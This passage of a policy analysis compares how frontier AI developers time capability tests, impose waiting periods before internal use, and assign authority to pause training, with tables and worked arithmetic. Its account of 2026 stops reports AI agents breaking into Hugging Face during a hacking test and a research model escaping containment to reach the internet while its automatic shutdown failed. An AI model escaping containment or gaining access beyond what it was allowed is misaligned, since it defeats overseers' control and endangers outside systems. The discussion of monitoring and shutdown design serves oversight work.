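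The choice of data also matters. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, and called the best method an open research question. Suppose a model improves as much in coding as a tenfold increase in compute would allow, but not at all in biology. If the company weights the two equally on a logarithmic scale, the average improvement is equivalent to a 3.2-fold increase in compute. A rule that requires new tests at fourfold growth would not apply, despite the tenfold gain in coding.

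### What the companies promised

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used both triggers. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the policy as requiring tests after every fourfold jump in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Thorough tests during training are slow, so Anthropic expected that a model might overshoot a threshold before the next test, and it designed its tests to give a warning somewhat below the level that worried it.

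OpenAI set a tighter interval in its 2023 draft framework. In a passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, it promised to test its frontier models at every twofold increase in effective compute during training. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In its 2025 revision, it promised only to test its most powerful models regularly.

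Meta, Cohere and Nvidia had no rule on when or how often to test in the policies that METR compared in March 2025.

Anthropic had already doubled its own testing interval to six months in October 2024. It disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit, and that the extra days had improved them. It also found that testing every three months took effort away from making tests thorough and developing better methods.

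Under the new version, Anthropic would "routinely" make a quick check of whether a model was notably more capable than the last fully tested one. A model met that standard if its effective compute had grown fourfold or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If neither applied, no further testing was required, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it. If either applied, the full tests and the decision based on them should ideally take about a month.

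*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects to the word "routinely" because the policy set no interval for the quick check itself. A model could pass the fourfold mark weeks before anyone checked. The post argues for a firm promise of full testing at least every six months instead.

The officer could also shorten the interval for a model that tested just below a threshold, by limiting further training to less than fourfold growth. This was sensible, because a company has less room for error close to a limit and should test more often there.

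Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, the amount of computation a model spends on answering, or the tools and permissions it has. For their most capable models on the market, they must generally send regulators an updated report at least every six months.

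| Policy | Growth in effective compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | 3 months |
| OpenAI draft, 2023 | Twofold, during training | Continual updates |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to early 2026 | Fourfold | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar gains |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Developer decides | Developer decides, with reports at least every 6 months for top models |
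| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Risk report every 3 to 6 months |

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic mentions the fourfold rule only in the list of past changes. The company must still include test results for every model its risk reports cover, but it now has to publish the reports on a fixed schedule and does not have to test again partway through a large training run. It says it will not publish a risk report with each new model. It promises a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model, but the company itself now decides which models qualify.

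GovAI thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it would not follow. It also worried that other developers would treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI's current rule, which makes lighter tests of updated models optional, is already much looser than a test at every doubling of compute.

### How long fourfold growth takes

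If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the number of months it takes to grow fourfold is:

t = 12 × ln 4 / ln g

An older estimate multiplies 4.5-fold annual growth in computation by threefold annual growth from better algorithms, which gives g = 13.5 and t = 6.4 months. For a trigger other than fourfold growth, the formula uses that trigger's growth factor instead of 4.

Anthropic has published two other sets of figures. Its May 2025 policy put growth in training computation at 4.2-fold a year from about 2018 to May 2024, and the gain from algorithms at 2.8-fold a year. With an informal estimate of threefold a year for later improvements such as fine-tuning, the combined growth was about 35-fold a year. The worked example in its July 2026 policy uses threefold yearly growth from each of computation and algorithms, or ninefold in total. If progress in that example doubled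 its normal rate, the total would grow 81-fold in a year, because the company would make two years' progress in one.

| Assumption | g | Months to twofold | Months to fourfold | Months to sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2026 example | 9 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Anthropic's 2025 estimate, without later improvements | 11.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| Older estimate | 13.5 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic's 2025 estimate, with later improvements | 35 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
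| Twice the rate in the 2026 example | 81 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The last row may be the closest to Anthropic's position in late 2026, since METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Fourfold growth would take 5.8 months at the low end of METR's uncertainty range (1.3 times as fast) and 2.5 months at the high end (3 times). The conversion is rough because METR measured benchmark performance and the ninefold figure is only an example.

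The fourfold compute trigger comes before the six-month limit only if g is above 16. Under the original three-month limit, g would have had to exceed 256. At the older rates for computation and algorithms, the six-month limit would have come first, and the compute trigger would have mattered only for an unusually large step. At 81-fold growth, the compute trigger would come more than two months before the six-month limit. If the pace of progress really has doubled, Anthropic gave up its compute trigger in the year when it would have begun to come first regularly.

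The formula can also be used to check the safety margin in the first policy. Anthropic intended its tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that tested just under the warning level could grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a factor of 1.5 to cover the test and the response. That remaining margin would last about eight weeks at 13.5-fold annual growth and less than five weeks at 81-fold growth.

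Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in 2024. It admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that it could not make such predictions confidently with its methods. The eight weeks were therefore less secure than the arithmetic suggests.

### What each trigger can miss

One clear advantage of a compute trigger is that it can prompt a test in the middle of a run. Suppose a new run will use 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model. If it proceeds at a constant speed for 12 weeks, it will pass the fourfold threshold after three weeks. A company relying on a six-month timer might not test the model until after the run.

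But much of a model's ability comes from outside pretraining. Engineers can give it better tools, let it reason for longer or train it further at low cost. Anthropic's first policy recognised this by counting a model as dangerous if extra work costing less than 1% of its total training could make it so. Extra work on that scale falls far short of fourfold growth in computation.

On Anthropic's 2025 figures, computation and algorithms take 6.7 months to produce fourfold growth. Later improvements would contribute another factor of 1.9 over the same period, bringing the total to 7.4. Anthropic used calendar time for the later improvements because it had no better way to measure them.

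A timer has the opposite weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the time horizon of Opus 4.5 but came out only two and a half months later, so a three-month timer started at the release of Opus 4.5 would not yet have run out. In quiet periods, a timer can also require staff to re-test a model that has barely changed.

A trigger based on capability is circular, because someone has to test a model to know that it is significantly more capable. Otherwise, such a trigger seems to solve both problems, since capability is what the company cares about. Anthropic's two-step system partly avoided the circularity by using cheap automated tests to decide whether to run expensive ones, but a dangerous ability that the cheap tests miss never reaches the second step. The 30-day rule in the 2026 policy is also circular, since it depends on the company first judging a model to be riskier.

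Developers could instead re-test at events that don't require measurement. Legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026 would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally. The start of a training run is hard to overlook. But a company would still need triggers based on time and compute growth to cover what happens between these events, and it could postpone an assessment by calling a new model an update.

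The triggers work best together, with a new test due as soon as any one of them applies. The EU code's list is useful because it includes the computation a model uses to answer and the tools available to it, which a count of training computation leaves out. But developers choose their own trigger levels and could set them so high that they rarely prompt a new test.

### Holding a model back until time has passed

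A company that reaches a trigger has to test the model, but its staff may keep using it while they wait for the result. A compulsory wait would bar some uses of the model until a set time had passed.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced an experimental delay. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

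*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced this, also called for a legal speed limit. It suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified government agency could then make much longer. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage at length. The wait is mainly meant to stop models from building their own successors, generation after generation, without human intervention or understanding, but it would also give useful extra time for testing.

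The main purpose of an earlier proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), is testing. A legislature would set a minimum wait of 10 days before internal deployment, which might later rise to 90. Until the wait ended, staff could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing. For each checkpoint, the developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. Even a slight change to the weights would produce a different hash, so the developer could not test one version and then quietly use another.

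The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. Without this fixed comparison, a developer could divide a large improvement into many small steps and never trigger the rule. A developer that wrongly claimed its model was exempt would face a penalty, which would give it a reason to test early. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt.

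An emergency exception covers cases where a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained a corrected one that could counter it. The auditor could authorise early use of that one checkpoint, for that incident only, and the legislature or a standards body would then confirm or withdraw the permission. The exception is narrow enough to prevent routine abuse, but it would help only if the auditor could answer within hours, since some of the incidents of 2026 unfolded faster than a committee could meet.

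The next table compares the proposed waits with METR's minimum of one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation and with the EU code's 20 business days (about 28 calendar days). The second column uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Wait | Growth in capability during the wait | Time for METR's evaluation | Time for 20 business days of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.07 times | Only at the fast end | No |
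| 14 days | 1.09 times | Barely | No |
| 60 days | 1.5 times | Yes | Yes |
| 90 days | 1.8 times | Yes | Yes |

The EU figure is in line with AEF-1, a separate evaluation standard quoted by miclchen, according to which assessing a substantially novel system often takes at least 20 business days. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 would just have met that standard, if its access lasted until release day. A wait of 10 or 14 days would still let a company run its own automated tests and look for obvious problems, but most outside testers would need longer.

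annawang expects the necessary time to grow, because some problems take longer to appear in more capable models. Examples include faults that arise only when many copies work together, during very long tasks, or after a model has built up a memory of earlier work.

A wait would not cover everything that can go wrong before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test, the kind of test a developer would run during the wait. The developer would still need secure test environments and live monitoring from the first day.

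### How much a wait would slow things down

Some of the strongest criticism comes from supporters of the idea who consider 60 to 90 days too short. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how quickly AI could automate its own development. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest model to make a similar estimate for artificial superintelligence (ASI).

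| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) | Gould and Bostock |

The delay can be longer than the wait itself, presumably because slower research postpones each new model and the effects accumulate. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is limited because researchers keep using the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra "year or two" he had hoped for in an earlier essay.

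The two estimates are not independent, since they come from the same underlying model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A law covering only significantly more capable models might have less effect.

These figures are a fair test of how well the wait slows AI progress, but they are little help in judging its value for risk indicators. A 60-day wait that postponed superintelligence by only four months would still let a company finish a full round of tests before it relied on a new model for research. For that purpose, lengthening the wait from 14 to 60 days matters more than lengthening it from 60 to 90.

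People who mainly want to slow progress have other options. One is to cap the share of computing power that a company may spend on making its models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such a cap as similar to a wait or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research at once while a wait has more effect in the long term. The AI Futures Project has also floated a rule that only models trained at least nine months earlier may help with AI research. At METR's doubling time, capability grows almost sixfold in nine months, so this would be a far heavier restriction than Amodei's.

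### Cost, competition and idle time

A company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", and called even a one-off six-week delay very substantial. On Lifland's estimates, a 60-day or 90-day wait could use up most of such a lead. That helps explain why Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself and wants the longer one required by law, which would bind its American competitors equally.

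An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and a wait of two or three months is a compromise between that fear and the need for caution. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. They disagree mostly about how long safety research will take, and no test of a single model can settle that.

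Another objection is that expensive hardware and staff would stand idle during the wait. annawang's proposal lets a developer keep training the same model, so they need not be idle. annawang rejected a stricter version that would also have blocked further training, because it would have given developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also have kept improving their algorithms during the pause, and could have applied all the improvements at once when training resumed, producing a sudden jump.

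Waits can also overlap. If a developer files a checkpoint every week under a 10-day rule, then after the first 10 days staff always have an approved checkpoint that is between 10 and 17 days old. The main drawback is that they work with a slightly older model. Because training continues during the waits, they also don't protect against harm during training.

Testers may finish early, in which case the remaining days seem wasted. A developer could instead release the model to its researchers as soon as it passed, and annawang lists a wait that ends on meeting some condition as one option. But the company would then have a strong reason to choose quick tests and hurry through them. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month interval suggests that time pressure can make tests worse. A fixed minimum removes the reward for finishing early. It works best alongside a condition, so that staff can start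 using the model only at the later of two dates:

start of use = the later of (filing date + wait) and (date the model passes its tests)

If the company only had to wait 60 days, it could do almost nothing in that time and then go ahead, while a condition with no fixed wait would let it rush.

Some faults appear only when people use a model for real work, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. OpenAI concluded from that case that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Repeating the same tests over a longer wait would probably not have found the model's faults.

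Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, therefore proposes that companies wait until the public has been using a model for at least 90 days before they use it to build its successor. Patel argues that this would help developers find and correct alignment problems. Brinton proposes a simpler rule, that companies should use only publicly released models for their own research, but accepts that it would not slow progress enough by itself. Since Anthropic's best internal model has been about two months ahead of its public one, Brinton's rule might at first have much the same effect as a 60-day wait.

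Both rules would deal with the danger raised in *Beware delaying public deployment*, that companies keep developing and using models internally while holding them back from the public. But they would also give a company a reason to release a model early, because its researchers could not use the model until it was public. With a model like Astra, which can attack well-protected systems, a hurried release could cause the harm that the tests are meant to prevent. It would be safer to test the model in isolation first, then let a small, closely monitored group of staff use it for work other than building its successor, and release it publicly only once its safeguards had passed their own tests.

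## Who can delay or halt a model between board meetings

Although waiting periods are scheduled, an alarm can come at any time, so somebody must be able to stop the work without first calling a board meeting. A company can give named people standing authority, which is power granted in advance, to delay or halt work. In the earlier worked example, standing authority cut the worst delay from 5.75 months to 2.75. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work on their most capable models several times in 2026.

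### What a standing authority has to settle

If a policy says only that senior managers may pause development when necessary, staff still have to work out who may do it, how, and for how long, all while the problem is getting worse. A usable rule specifies seven things in advance. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part | What the company decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which readings or events justify a stop | A model reaches the internet without permission |
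| Holder and deputies | Who may order the stop | The head of security or either of two deputies, acting alone |
| Scope | Which work they may stop | Training, tests, internal use and public release |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides in time | The work stops after 30 minutes |
| Duration | How long the order lasts | Until someone lifts it, with a written review every 72 hours |
| Restart | Who may lift the order | The chief executive and the chief risk officer together, once the repair has passed a test |
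| Board review | When directors examine the decision | Notice within a day and a review within a week |

Whoever has the authority to delay or halt a model needs deputies, because people sleep and travel. Suppose the company can reach each named person within 15 minutes 90% of the time. If only one person has the authority, one alarm in ten has to wait longer. If three people have it and any of them can act alone, only one in a thousand does, provided their absences are unrelated. A company retreat or a network failure could make all three unreachable at once, which is one reason to also have a default for when nobody can be reached. Requiring two people to agree makes delays more likely. If the company names only two, at least one will be out of reach for 19% of alarms.

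The power to delay or halt a model has to cover the activity that poses the danger. Holding back a public release, for example, does not stop a model that is attacking other systems from inside a training run. A narrow power is often enough, however, and people will use it more readily because cutting off one model's internet access, say, disrupts much less work than stopping every run in the company.

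Restarting work should be harder than stopping it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident, while a mistaken stop usually wastes some hours of work. Whoever restarts it also needs evidence that the repair succeeded, which the person who stopped it did not have time to collect.

### What the companies have put in writing

Under OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and can't veto leadership's decisions. The first version, from 2023, included a fast-track procedure for severe risks that developed quickly, and it let the board reverse leadership's decisions.

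The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees those decisions, gained a more explicit power to halt releases in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied with the change, so OpenAI gave them undertakings. The committee, which belongs to the foundation, can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

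The undertakings give the committee an unusually strong power to overrule executives. But its express power to halt applies to releases, so it is less clear what the committee could do about a training run or internal use. The undertakings also don't specify how quickly the committee must meet to use its power.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can act together without the board, which learns of their decision afterwards and could then overrule them. Anthropic has not made clear whether the officer could stop a model that the chief executive wanted to continue, which is when a separate safety officer would matter most.

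Google DeepMind relies on councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which "appropriate" governance bodies review and approve. Google's examples were the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust and Compliance Council. Outsiders can't tell from this which council would decide in a particular case, or whether one person could act before it met.

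| Company | Who can stop a model | Who can overrule them | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The leadership, and alerted teams for a single activity | The Safety and Security Committee, for releases | The committee's power over training, and who may lift an emergency pause |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after the decision | What happens if the two disagree |
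| Google DeepMind | One or more councils, through the response plan | Not stated in the framework | Which council decides, and who can act before it meets |

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule for its most urgent alerts, introduced in August 2026, comes closest to a complete standing authority in these documents. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alarm is false.

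The best feature of this rule is that it defaults to a pause when an argument is unresolved, and staff don't have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a run. It also gives the decision to people who are already looking at the evidence, so they don't lose time briefing an executive.

Three teams share the power to order a pause, but OpenAI has not explained what happens if the research team, whose work is at stake, thinks the alarm is false and the security team does not. Letting any one team order the pause would be safer. The rule covers "the activity", which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes as the training run or evaluation concerned. If the same model is also running elsewhere, someone has to decide whether to stop that work too. The August announcement does not specify who may restart a paused activity or when the board hears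 about it.

Half an hour is a compromise between needless stops and time for a real attack to continue. Suppose that staff clear half of the remaining false alarms every ten minutes. The share still unresolved after t minutes is then:

2^(−t/10)

After 30 minutes, an eighth of false alarms are still unresolved. The table assumes that there are 100 false alarms a month and that staff keep checking at the same rate after they stop the work. A false alarm that is still unresolved takes another 14 minutes on average to clear.

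| Time allowed before stopping | Needless stops a month | Total time stopped | Extra time for a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 24 hours | None |
| 30 minutes | 12 or 13 | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 1 or 2 | 23 minutes | 60 minutes |

Waiting 30 minutes before stopping, instead of stopping at once, prevents 21 hours of stopped work a month. Waiting another 30 minutes prevents less than three more hours, which is too little to justify the delay if a real attack can do harm in that time. These figures leave out the time needed to restart a large run, which would add to the time lost in needless stops.

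Suppose also that an hour of stopped work costs $50,000 and that one real attack happens each month. Stopping at once would then cost about $1 million a month more than the 30-minute rule. It would still be the better choice if an attacker, or the model itself, could do more than $1 million of damage in the extra half-hour. Someone copying a model's weights could easily do that, so a developer should stop some activities first and investigate afterwards.

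OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its November safeguards include training without an internet connection and automatically stopping the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 30-minute check is still better for ambiguous alerts, where human review can add to the automated judgement.

### The stops of 2026

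Some of the year's stops kept the public from using a finished model, while others interrupted training without the public noticing.

| Stop | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos hold | Hacking safeguards not ready | Public release | About four months, February to June | Safeguards ready |
| OpenAI's training pause | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence on Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | More secure environments and wider monitoring |
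| OpenAI's held run | The same concerns | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No end date given in August | Evidence from smaller runs and tests |
| OpenAI's Astra restrictions | Critical hacking ability could not be ruled out | Work that did not meet stricter security rules | Different for each workload | Meeting those rules |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model's escape on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | 11 days | Checked repairs and more adversarial testing |
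| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A higher standard for the next generation | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Enough progress on security and alignment |
| Anthropic's release hold | Misuse classifiers below standard | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better classifiers |
| Anthropic's internal limit | Need for more testing and controls | Full internal deployment of one model | Not disclosed | Stronger monitoring and controls |

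The companies have presented most of the year's stops as decisions by the company as a whole. They have not published who proposed each stop, who approved it, whether anyone objected or whether the board took part. Outsiders therefore can't use the stops to check whether the formal decision rights work as written.

Anthropic finished training a Mythos-class model in February and at first gave access to only a few partners, so that they could strengthen their defences against hacking. It released the model to the public in June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). In October, Amodei replied to critics and cited the delay as one of nine costly decisions that Anthropic had made for safety, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). The cost in lost sales is not public. Amodei argued that the four months gave many companies time to prepare for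 AI with strong hacking abilities.

Immediately after the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. The two-week training pause was part of the same response. Forlini reports that it was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, and that work on customer products continued.

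OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the new monitoring also takes extra computing power, which OpenAI will not charge to customers.

OpenAI restricted Astra for a separate reason, since Astra was not involved in the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release. A member of its technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Many Astra and hacking-related workloads were still paused on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety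 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. This order was sensible because a broad stop also interrupts the research needed to end it.

The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned that model's training and planned a new run with better alignment.

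Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. By that account, the pause began on the day of the escape, five days before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, when it said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI has not published the cost of the pause.

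Before September, OpenAI had closed some of the connections that a model in training might use to reach the internet, but had kept others for measurements, logs and identity checks. OpenAI set its own AI agents to look for weaknesses, and they found ways to get limited internet access through nearly all of the services that used the remaining connections, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI then fixed the faults and tightened its network. It will keep frontier training offline until it judges its safeguards good enough. August's conditions for restarting had not prevented the September escape, so a decision to restart training needs at least as much scrutiny as a decision to stop it.

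Anthropic's autumn decisions were different because no incident had forced them. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining to meet a higher standard of security and alignment, and Lotz reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the decisions also diverted staff from other work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

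News reports sometimes confused this delay with Anthropic's hold on general releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but the essay passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) applies them to pretraining. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the release hold, which depends on better misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful requests. The distinction matters because delaying the next model's pretraining does not reduce any danger from a model that already exists.

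Outsiders also have trouble telling whether an announced delay changed a company's plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false announcement. Johnson reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". They could settle the question if Anthropic let them see the planned training schedule and computing records and publish their findings.

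### When a stop order does not stop the model

A person with the authority to halt a run also needs a shutdown mechanism that works. During the September escape, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot.

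The episode lasted nearly three hours, even though detection and the first human response took only 18 minutes. The 30-minute rule should have led to a pause within about 45 minutes of the escape. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic system had already stopped the run. A monitoring screen should therefore show both whether someone has ordered a stop and whether the model has stopped producing output.

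In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for tracking and stopping models across the company's research computers. The standard is 35 seconds from the decision to intervene until the model's output stops. The system connects to every research workload in which a model produces output, including reinforcement learning, evaluation and data processing. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and if it does go down, the models stop.

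If this had worked in September, the model would have stopped about 19 minutes after its escape. A faster switch would save only seconds more, since detection and the human decision would take up almost all of that time. If a system stops the models when it fails, an ordinary fault can interrupt harmless work across the company. That is usually better than leaving the models running when the system fails, provided faults are rare enough that engineers don't look for ways around it.

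The 35-second figure applies to research systems, so OpenAI needs other controls to withdraw a model from public use. A company would also benefit from rehearsing the stop on a real training run when few people are at work. A rehearsal can reveal a broken shutdown or an outdated phone number before an incident.

### Stop-work rules and trading halts

Other industries gave people the power to stop work long before AI companies did. At Toyota's car plants, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point, then stops if the problem hasn't been solved. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same form. In a 1992 Harvard case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky, Kazuhiro Mishina reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Most alarms therefore caused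 very little disruption, so workers could raise them freely.

Under US rules for offshore oil and gas, revised in 2013, everyone on a platform has the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must comply immediately. Only the person with ultimate authority on the platform can decide that the danger has passed and work may resume. An AI developer could adopt almost the same division, letting many people stop a training run but only a few restart it.

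The authority to halt work is not enough on its own. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig had it in 2010, but nobody used it in time to prevent the blowout that killed 11 people. A pressure test had given abnormal results, but the crew had found an explanation that made them seem harmless. A rule that paused work by default until someone could properly explain the readings would have helped more than another statement of the workers' right to halt work.

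Stock exchanges have gone furthest in making halts automatic. If the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes. They do so again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. In March 2020, trading halted on four days and resumed each time. Traders knew the trigger, scope, duration and conditions for restarting before the crisis began.

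Automatic halts also produce false stops. US exchanges introduced halts for individual shares in June 2010, and trades at mistaken prices triggered the first one, in the Washington Post Company. It did little harm because it lasted only five minutes. A more serious case came on 24 August 2015, when US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held shares that were not trading normally, so traders struggled to value the funds.

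In January 2016, China's stock exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days before the regulator suspended it. The two limits were close together, and investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell sooner, which made a halt more likely. Researchers who expect a stop to training could similarly rush to finish their runs first. A developer can reduce this problem by applying the stop to work already under way and giving no advantage to runs that started just before it.

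A market halt is easier to design than a halt on AI development because everyone can see share prices. It also applies to all traders at once, whereas an AI company's rivals may continue when it stops.

### Competitive loss and Anthropic's retreat

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. According to Axios, the company reasoned that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

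*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a clause in the new policy under which Anthropic would delay AI development and deployment "as needed" in certain circumstances. The delay would last until the company had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a lead over competitors. If Anthropic had no lead, it would therefore have little or no duty to wait, however dangerous its model was.

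Anthropic's executives kept the power to stop a model and used it in November, but nothing in the company's public account suggests that the policy required them to. Different executives, or the same ones under more pressure, could have chosen otherwise. Standing authority lets executives stop a model quickly, but a stop is predictable only if a firm trigger requires it.

OpenAI has a similar exception. It wrote in its 2025 framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, AI News reports. OpenAI promised to first confirm rigorously that circumstances had changed. Each company's safeguards therefore depend partly on what the least careful frontier company does.

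The year's stops suggest that the worry about rivals, though reasonable, applies much more to long delays than to short ones. At METR's doubling time, the best models' capability grows by about 7% in 11 days, 9% in two weeks and 30% in six weeks, and slightly more than doubles in four months. Those figures probably overstate what a company loses, because its researchers keep working on other things. A pause of a few hours to investigate an alert hardly affects a company's position in the race. Concern about stopping while rivals continue is therefore little reason to weaken an emergency power.

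The concern about falling behind competitors has more force for longer stops. A summary published by Fudan University describes a proposed pause that would start only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped together and others could verify it, on the reasoning that a company pausing alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants tools to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries, according to Forlini. Amodei opposes a general pause but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

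Investors may also punish a delay less than executives expect. The LessWrong post describes an imagined future in which failed safety checks force Anthropic to stop, and guesses that the company would lose perhaps $2 billion of its value a day. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when it announced its real delay on 30 November. The situations are very different, since the imagined stop follows bad test results and has no clear end. The rise may also have had other causes, including rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. Still, the rise is some evidence that a planned, limited delay need not frighten shareholders.

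### Conflicts of interest, needless stops and reluctance

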